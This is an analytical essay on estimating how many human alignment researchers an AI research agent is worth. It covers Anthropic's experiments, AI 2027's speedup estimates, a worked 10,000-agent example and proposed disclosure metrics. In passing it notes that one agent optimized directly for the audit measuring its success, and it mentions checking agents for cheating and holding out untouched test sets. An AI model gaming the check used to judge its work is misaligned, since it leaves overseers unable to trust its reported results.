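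Chen and colleagues separately tested whether agents benefit from human ideas. They compared 30 teams that each started from one of the human proposals with 30 that chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. For jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents on a team a different human idea. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams without guidance finished highest. Even the unguided agents had plenty of human ideas to build on, because every team in August began by surveying the research literature. This may explain why the findings seem to conflict with the April result.

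### A successor model trained in 60 hours

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap across ten alignment failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

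Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used about 2,400 examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio appears to compare amounts of training data, so it shouldn't be applied to labor. The agent also optimized directly for the audit used to measure its success, while Anthropic's production training has to cover many things the audit doesn't test.

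### Several exchange rates from the same results

To estimate how many human researchers one of the April agents was worth, we can start with the human labor. If the two humans worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, their time would have cost $16,800, not counting the computing power they used.

| Measure | Humans | Agents | Agents ÷ humans |
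|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.23 | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| Score per 100 hours of work | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Score per $10,000 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 3.9 |

The agents' final scores were more than four times as high as the humans'. Per hour of work, each agent was worth about 0.6 of a person. Since agents work around the clock, that hourly rate would make each one worth about 2.5 people. All three figures come from the same experiment and are calculated correctly.

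The August results allow a slightly better estimate, based on how much work the agents needed to match the best human result. On deception, a team of five agents took 9.7 hours, or about 48 agent-hours. The winning human idea took its author up to eight hours, which makes an agent worth about a sixth of a researcher. But the 48 agent-hours include failed attempts, so the five losing human proposals should arguably count too. Together, the six proposals took up to 48 hours, which makes an agent worth one researcher.

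Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips on which it trained models, so 48 hours cost a little under $200. One human proposal cost up to $1,200, or about 6 times as much, and six cost up to $7,200, or about 37 times as much. The humans only wrote proposals, so these figures compare their writing time with the agents' time for the whole cycle of coding, training and revising.

### How long humans would have needed

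The April agents reached a score of 0.97, and nobody knows how long people would have taken to match it. The two humans spent a week tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones, then stopped. Their score of 0.23 is a reasonable baseline for judging new methods, but it doesn't measure the best that people can do.

One has to guess how they would have continued. The table assumes that they kept working the same hours:

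| If the two humans had kept going | Human hours to reach 0.97 | Human hours per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining another 0.23 every week | 470 | 0.6 |
| Closing 23 percent of the remaining gap every week | 1,500 | 1.9 |
| Getting stuck at 0.5 | No amount | No finite number |

In the middle row, progress slows as the score approaches 1. After n weeks the score is 1 − 0.77ⁿ, which reaches 0.97 after 13.4 weeks. Research often slows down like this, but it also often gets stuck until someone has a new idea. The experiment gives no way to choose between these rows.

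A score with a maximum also distorts the measure of how much each agent contributes. If Anthropic had run 18 agents instead of nine for the same five days, the score could have risen only from 0.97 to 1, so the score per agent-hour would have fallen by almost half even though each agent was just as capable.

Extra hours can stop helping well before a score reaches its maximum. In a larger version of the August study, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, working on ten failures together. The best acceptable method scored 39 out of 100 and came 80 hours before the end. Some methods scored higher, but they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In the remaining 960 or so agent-hours, the agents made 112 more submissions, none of them better. Counting labor alone would give those hours the same value as the hours that produced the best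 method.

### A baseline that would permit a conversion

A proper conversion needs to compare the amounts of work that people and agents take to reach the same result:

> researcher-equivalents per agent = human hours to reach a given score ÷ agent-hours to reach the same score

METR's expenditure horizon makes a similar comparison in money. For alignment research, the human side of the experiment would need several things that neither study had:

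- **The same job.** People would start with the same code, data and computing power as the agents, and could run experiments and see their scores. The experimenters would have to decide whether people could also use AI, since the answer would change the unit.
- **Researchers of known quality.** Several teams would take part, and the results would make clear whether an agent was being compared with a median researcher or a top one.
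- **A record of progress over time.** People would keep working until they passed a score that the agents had also passed, well below the maximum.
- **An untouched final test.** Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, set up a small experiment in this way. An agent could test its work on 338 questions as often as it liked, but another 337 were reserved for the version it finally chose.
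- **A count of the human help.** If people spend extra time writing directions for the agents, blocking shortcuts or checking for cheating, those hours reduce the labor that the agents save.

The last item could change the result considerably. If people would have needed 1,500 hours for the April problem, each of the 800 agent-hours replaced about 1.9 human hours. If supporting the agents took people 500 hours that a human team wouldn't have needed, the net figure falls to 1.25.

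The experts in TasteVal, who worked on research problems with a clear score, came closer to this kind of baseline than the humans in either Anthropic study. But TasteVal's main result was a ratio of computing power, and its problems weren't specifically about alignment.

Money is one obstacle to doing better. At $150 an hour, 1,500 hours of human work would cost $225,000 per team, or more than $1.1 million for five teams, compared with $18,000 for the agents. A lower target would reduce the cost. On the same assumption about slowing progress, a team of two would need about 300 hours of work in total to reach a score of 0.5, at a cost of about $45,000. Anthropic would then only need to look up when its agents first passed 0.5.

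## Converting a claimed headcount into quality-adjusted researcher-years

Converting a number of AI researchers into an amount of research requires adjusting for speed, duplicated effort, quality, tasks the AI can't do and limits on review. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the fullest published attempt, for AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher. They estimated the factor by which these AIs would speed up a company's algorithmic progress if its computing power for training didn't grow. Three methods gave factors of 417, 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

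### How 30 times the speed became 26 times the progress

The second method, which gave 26, starts with the company's human staff and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on the pace of progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | Small poll on computing power |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 times (1.5 to 6) | List of things extra workers could do |
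| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 times (1.25 to 5) | Square root of the 6.25 from the survey of eight |
| The AIs think more alike than people | 0.25 to 0.95 times | "Wild" guess |

The first three factors multiply to 52.5. The last is typically around a half, which brings the total to 26, with a 90 percent interval of 8 to 139.

The 7 allows for a shortage of machines. If everyone works 30 times as fast and the company has the same chips, each person has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own working time. Six AI safety researchers had answered a poll about how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60 percent of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought researchers at leading companies would suffer more, so they lowered this to 40 percent and extrapolated to a thirtieth:

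> 0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10) ≈ 0.26

They give the result as 22 percent, apparently because of an arithmetic error, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. The correct percentage would give nearly 8. Lowering the 60 percent to 40 makes a much bigger difference, because the original 60 percent would have given 14. That 60 percent was the answer from people who work on AI safety, so 14 may be the better figure for alignment research.

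Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered only afterward that AIs can also work nights and weekends. Lifland would therefore raise the figure from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because extra hours are worth less than faster thinking.

The factor of 3 for extra workers assumes that computing power is scarce. The extra workers could watch experiments, design them more carefully, and do research that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as theory and interpretability.

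### The methods that gave 417 and 24

The first method starts with the figure of 5 for a superhuman coder and multiplies it by seven guesses about what superhuman researchers would add. The two largest guesses are both for research taste. One is a factor of 2 to 8 from having more researchers think about each choice, and the other is a factor of 1.5 to 5 from having better researchers. The product is 417, with a 90 percent interval of 130 to 1,900.

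Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that this "feels too high" and that they consider the other two methods more reliable. A stronger reason to distrust it is that several of the factors save the same computing power. Stopping a failed experiment early saves less if the company has already made the experiment small. The factor of 5 for the superhuman coder also already includes gains from better priorities and smaller experiments, and the first method then multiplies it by further gains of both kinds.

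The third method uses the survey in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former AI company employees to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor. The company would have enough extra machines to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

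| Researcher | Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2, and 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months, and 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1, and 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 |

Most of the five people Forethought interviewed thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, but they disagreed about how far better management could get around it. One expected projects to go 10 to 100 times as fast if the company divided its resources better, and another expected a gain of 5 percent. Forethought found the five through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they mostly represent people who expect AI to progress quickly.

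Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the typical answer. They doubled it because the interviewees had estimated overall AI progress, about half of which comes from more computing power for training. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of the whole staff rather than of the best people. That gives about 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same figure of 2.5. The third method also leaves out the discount for AIs that think alike, and applying the same discount of about a half would reduce the 24 to about 12.

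Either way, the result is far below the claimed total. At this milestone the company has 50,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed, which comes to 1.5 million researcher-years per year before counting nights and weekends. The definition requires 30 times as many AIs as human researchers, so the human staff would be about 1,700. If they progressed at 25 times their normal pace, they would do about 42,000 human researcher-years of work per year. By this estimate, it takes 36 of the claimed researcher-years to match one human researcher-year.

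### Ten thousand automated alignment researchers

Suppose a company with 100 human alignment researchers announces that it also runs 10,000 automated ones. A researcher-year here means a year's work by the median researcher on the human team, counted as a hundredth of what that team achieves in a year without AI. If the company makes progress five times as fast as before, it gets 500 researcher-years per year.

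The example compares three kinds of AI. The first is as good as a median engineer and can do only the coding. The second is as good as a median alignment researcher and can do most of the work. The third is as good as a top researcher and can do everything except the final human review.

| Input | Engineer | Median researcher | Top researcher | Sourced or illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | Illustrative: human speed, but all 168 hours of the week |
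| Parallel exponent (λ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Sourced: between Davidson's 0.4 and Greenblatt's 0.55, both of them guesses |
| Quality | 1 | 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 sourced from the survey of eight; the engineer's 1 illustrative |
| Share of tasks covered | 50 percent | 90 percent | 100 percent | Illustrative |
| Review capacity, compared with the team's old output | 5 times | 5 times | 5 times | Illustrative |

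The engineer's quality is 1 because a median engineer presumably codes about as well as a median researcher. The 50 percent is the share of time that Kwa assumed researchers used to spend on code. The 90 percent is a round figure that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also uses, in an example where that share of scientific work is routine and the rest is insight.

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Speed.** Each copy does 4.4 years of work per year, so the 10,000 do 44,000.
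2. **Parallel loss.** There are 100 times as many AIs as humans, but at λ = 0.5 they do only 10 times as much. With the extra hours, that is 44 times the human team's output, or 4,400 researcher-years.
3. **Quality.** The top-researcher AI does 6.25 times as much as this, or 27,500.
4. **Coverage.** People still do the remaining tasks at their old speed, so Amdahl's law applies. For the median researcher, the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 44), or 8.3.
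5. **Review.** People can check only five times as many results as the team used to produce, and nobody uses a result before then.

The last step limits the number of results, but each result from a better researcher may be worth more. The survey's factor of 3.25 for choosing and interpreting experiments mainly reflects more valuable results, while the rest of the 6.25 mainly reflects a larger number of them. For the top researcher, the reviewed output is therefore worth about 16 times (5 × 3.25) what the human team produced.

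| Researcher-years per year | Engineer | Median researcher | Top researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed headcount | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After speed | 44,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| After parallel loss | 4,400 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| After quality | 4,400 | 4,400 | 27,500 |
| After coverage | 196 | 830 | 27,500 |
| After review | 196 | 500 | 1,625 |
| Gain over the 100 humans alone | 96 | 400 | 1,525 |

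So the 10,000 automated researchers add about 100 to 1,500 researcher-years per year. The example leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, which would lower the totals for work that needs a lot of it. It also leaves out the benefit of ranking results so that people review the best ones first, which would raise the totals wherever review limits output.

Coverage may be even narrower today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At 26 percent coverage, 10,000 AIs of median quality would add only 34 researcher-years. That figure understates AI's contribution, because AI also helps people with much of the remaining work. But AI could complete a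 smaller share of alignment work than of the company's research and development as a whole.

### Which input matters most

This table changes one input at a time, starting from the median-researcher case:

| Change | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 830 | 500 |
| AIs 30 times as fast | 990 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 copies instead of 10,000 | 980 | 500 |
| λ of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 660 | 500 |
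| 50 percent coverage | 196 | 196 |
| 100 percent coverage | 4,400 | 500 |
| A top researcher's choice of experiments | 2,700 | 1,625 |
| Twice the review capacity | 830 | 830 |

Before review, coverage has the largest effect. Raising it from 50 to 100 percent multiplies the total by 22, while running 100 times as many copies increases the total by less than a fifth. After review, the number of copies makes no difference over a wide range. A company with only 1,000 automated researchers would get the same 500 researcher-years.

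Review matters most for the top-researcher AI, whose total falls from 27,500 to 1,625. Five times the old review capacity may be too low an estimate here, since the 100 humans have no other research to do and could all become reviewers. But if they don't trust the AI, each result takes longer to check.

Amdahl's law treats coverage pessimistically because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0. With an elasticity of 0.5, the engineer's total rises from 196 to about 300, and the median researcher's total before review rises from 830 to 1,800. Review would still limit the median researcher to 500.

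The choice of unit matters as much as any of these inputs. Another possible unit is the number of median humans a team would need to match the same pace, assuming it had enough reviewers. Human teams also lose efficiency as they grow, so at λ = 0.5 the three AIs would be equivalent to about 380, 2,500 and 26,000 people. The claim of 10,000 is then too high for the first two AIs and too low for the third. Someone planning how soon a research program will finish needs the original unit, while someone comparing the AI with a hiring plan needs this one.

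### Counting the same loss twice

With so many discounts, it is easy to apply one twice, most likely the one for duplicated work, which already lowers λ in Tadepalli's definition. Suppose someone uses the effective-number formula to reduce 10,000 similar copies to 99 independent ones, then also applies λ = 0.5. The median-researcher total before review would fall from 830 to about 330.

Some extra discount is still reasonable, because λ is estimated from human teams and copies of one model are probably more alike than human colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland's diversity factor is meant to cover only this difference. They first add copies of a varied human staff, then ask how much the company loses because its AIs are less varied.

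Poor research taste can also be counted twice. If an AI matches a median researcher in tests of whole projects, including the choice of experiments, the result already reflects its taste. Reducing the total by another fifth because the AI did badly on TASTE would count the same weakness again. But if the tests covered only coding, the total still needs a separate discount for taste.

Gains can also be counted twice. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into an economic model of AI research in which better AI already improves the quality of research labor. They explicitly assume "no double counting", meaning the model's measure of researcher quality doesn't already include skill at designing experiments. If it does, their result counts some of the improvement twice.

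Human review may already be part of the work that AI doesn't cover. In the example, coverage refers only to producing results, and review comes afterward. If the 10 percent left to humans had been mostly review, applying the limit on review would have counted much of that work twice.

Surveys of time saved have a similar ambiguity. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A scientist who reports saving eight hours may or may not have already subtracted the checking time, so subtracting it from the reported figure could count it twice.

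The extra hours an AI works can also be counted twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AIs don't sleep but left the interview result unchanged, because they understood that the interviewees had already taken this into account.

### What a headcount claim should report

Outsiders could check most of these steps if companies published a few more numbers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 for tracking how far AI has automated its own development and whether people can still oversee it. They didn't design them for converting headcounts, but several would supply the missing inputs:

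| Input | What a company could report | Related metric |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick and quality | Results of AIs and of people with a stated level of skill on the same alignment tasks | Trials that compare AI, human and mixed teams |
| Size and quality of the human team | Number and seniority of researchers on each team, and how much their performance varies | Headcount and distribution of performance |
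| Copies and speed | How many copies run at once, for how many hours, and how long the same tasks take people | Distribution of computing power, for the machines used |
| Coverage | How researchers divide their time, and how this changes as AI takes over tasks | Time-tracking software |
| Review | Share of AI outputs with defects, separated by how closely people checked them | Retrospective reviews of oversight |

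Chan and colleagues recommend stating the human skill level in every comparison. An employer can also use its own standard for staff. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the organization. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Such a standard is clearer than "human-level", as long as the employer explains what it requires.

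Chan and colleagues suggest salaries, code changes or computing budgets as rough measures of performance, but acknowledge that these may miss the most important research. Time-tracking software has a similar weakness, since it can't record someone thinking about a problem away from the computer. It also raises privacy concerns.

Defects are probably the hardest metric to report, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take more effort than most of the others. People can usually agree on whether code has a bug, but they may disagree about whether a paper is wrong, and may find the mistake only long after publication. For alignment, it would help to report the figures for routine experiments separately from those for judgments about future models.

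None of the 14 metrics directly measures how much productivity is lost when many copies work in parallel. A company could measure this by timing groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies on the same set of problems, then publish the results. It would have to give each group the same computing power per copy, or the times would reflect a shortage of machines as well as duplicated work.

Existing disclosures don't give enough information for this conversion. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday counts only running time. The company also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction. This is some evidence of which work the agents cover, but sorting the researchers' own hours into the same phases would show more clearly which work is left to them.

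Some of these numbers would reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses, so Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive ones only to auditors or government officials, or publishing them as industry-wide totals.

In the median-researcher example, a company could say that it runs 10,000 copies of the AI around the clock at human working speed, and that they match the median of its 100 alignment researchers on a published set of tasks. It could add that the copies can do 90 percent of the work those researchers used to do, that a hundredfold increase in workers yields ten times the output, and that its reviewers can now check five times as many results. An outsider could then calculate the figure of 500 researcher-years and dispute any of the numbers used to reach it.
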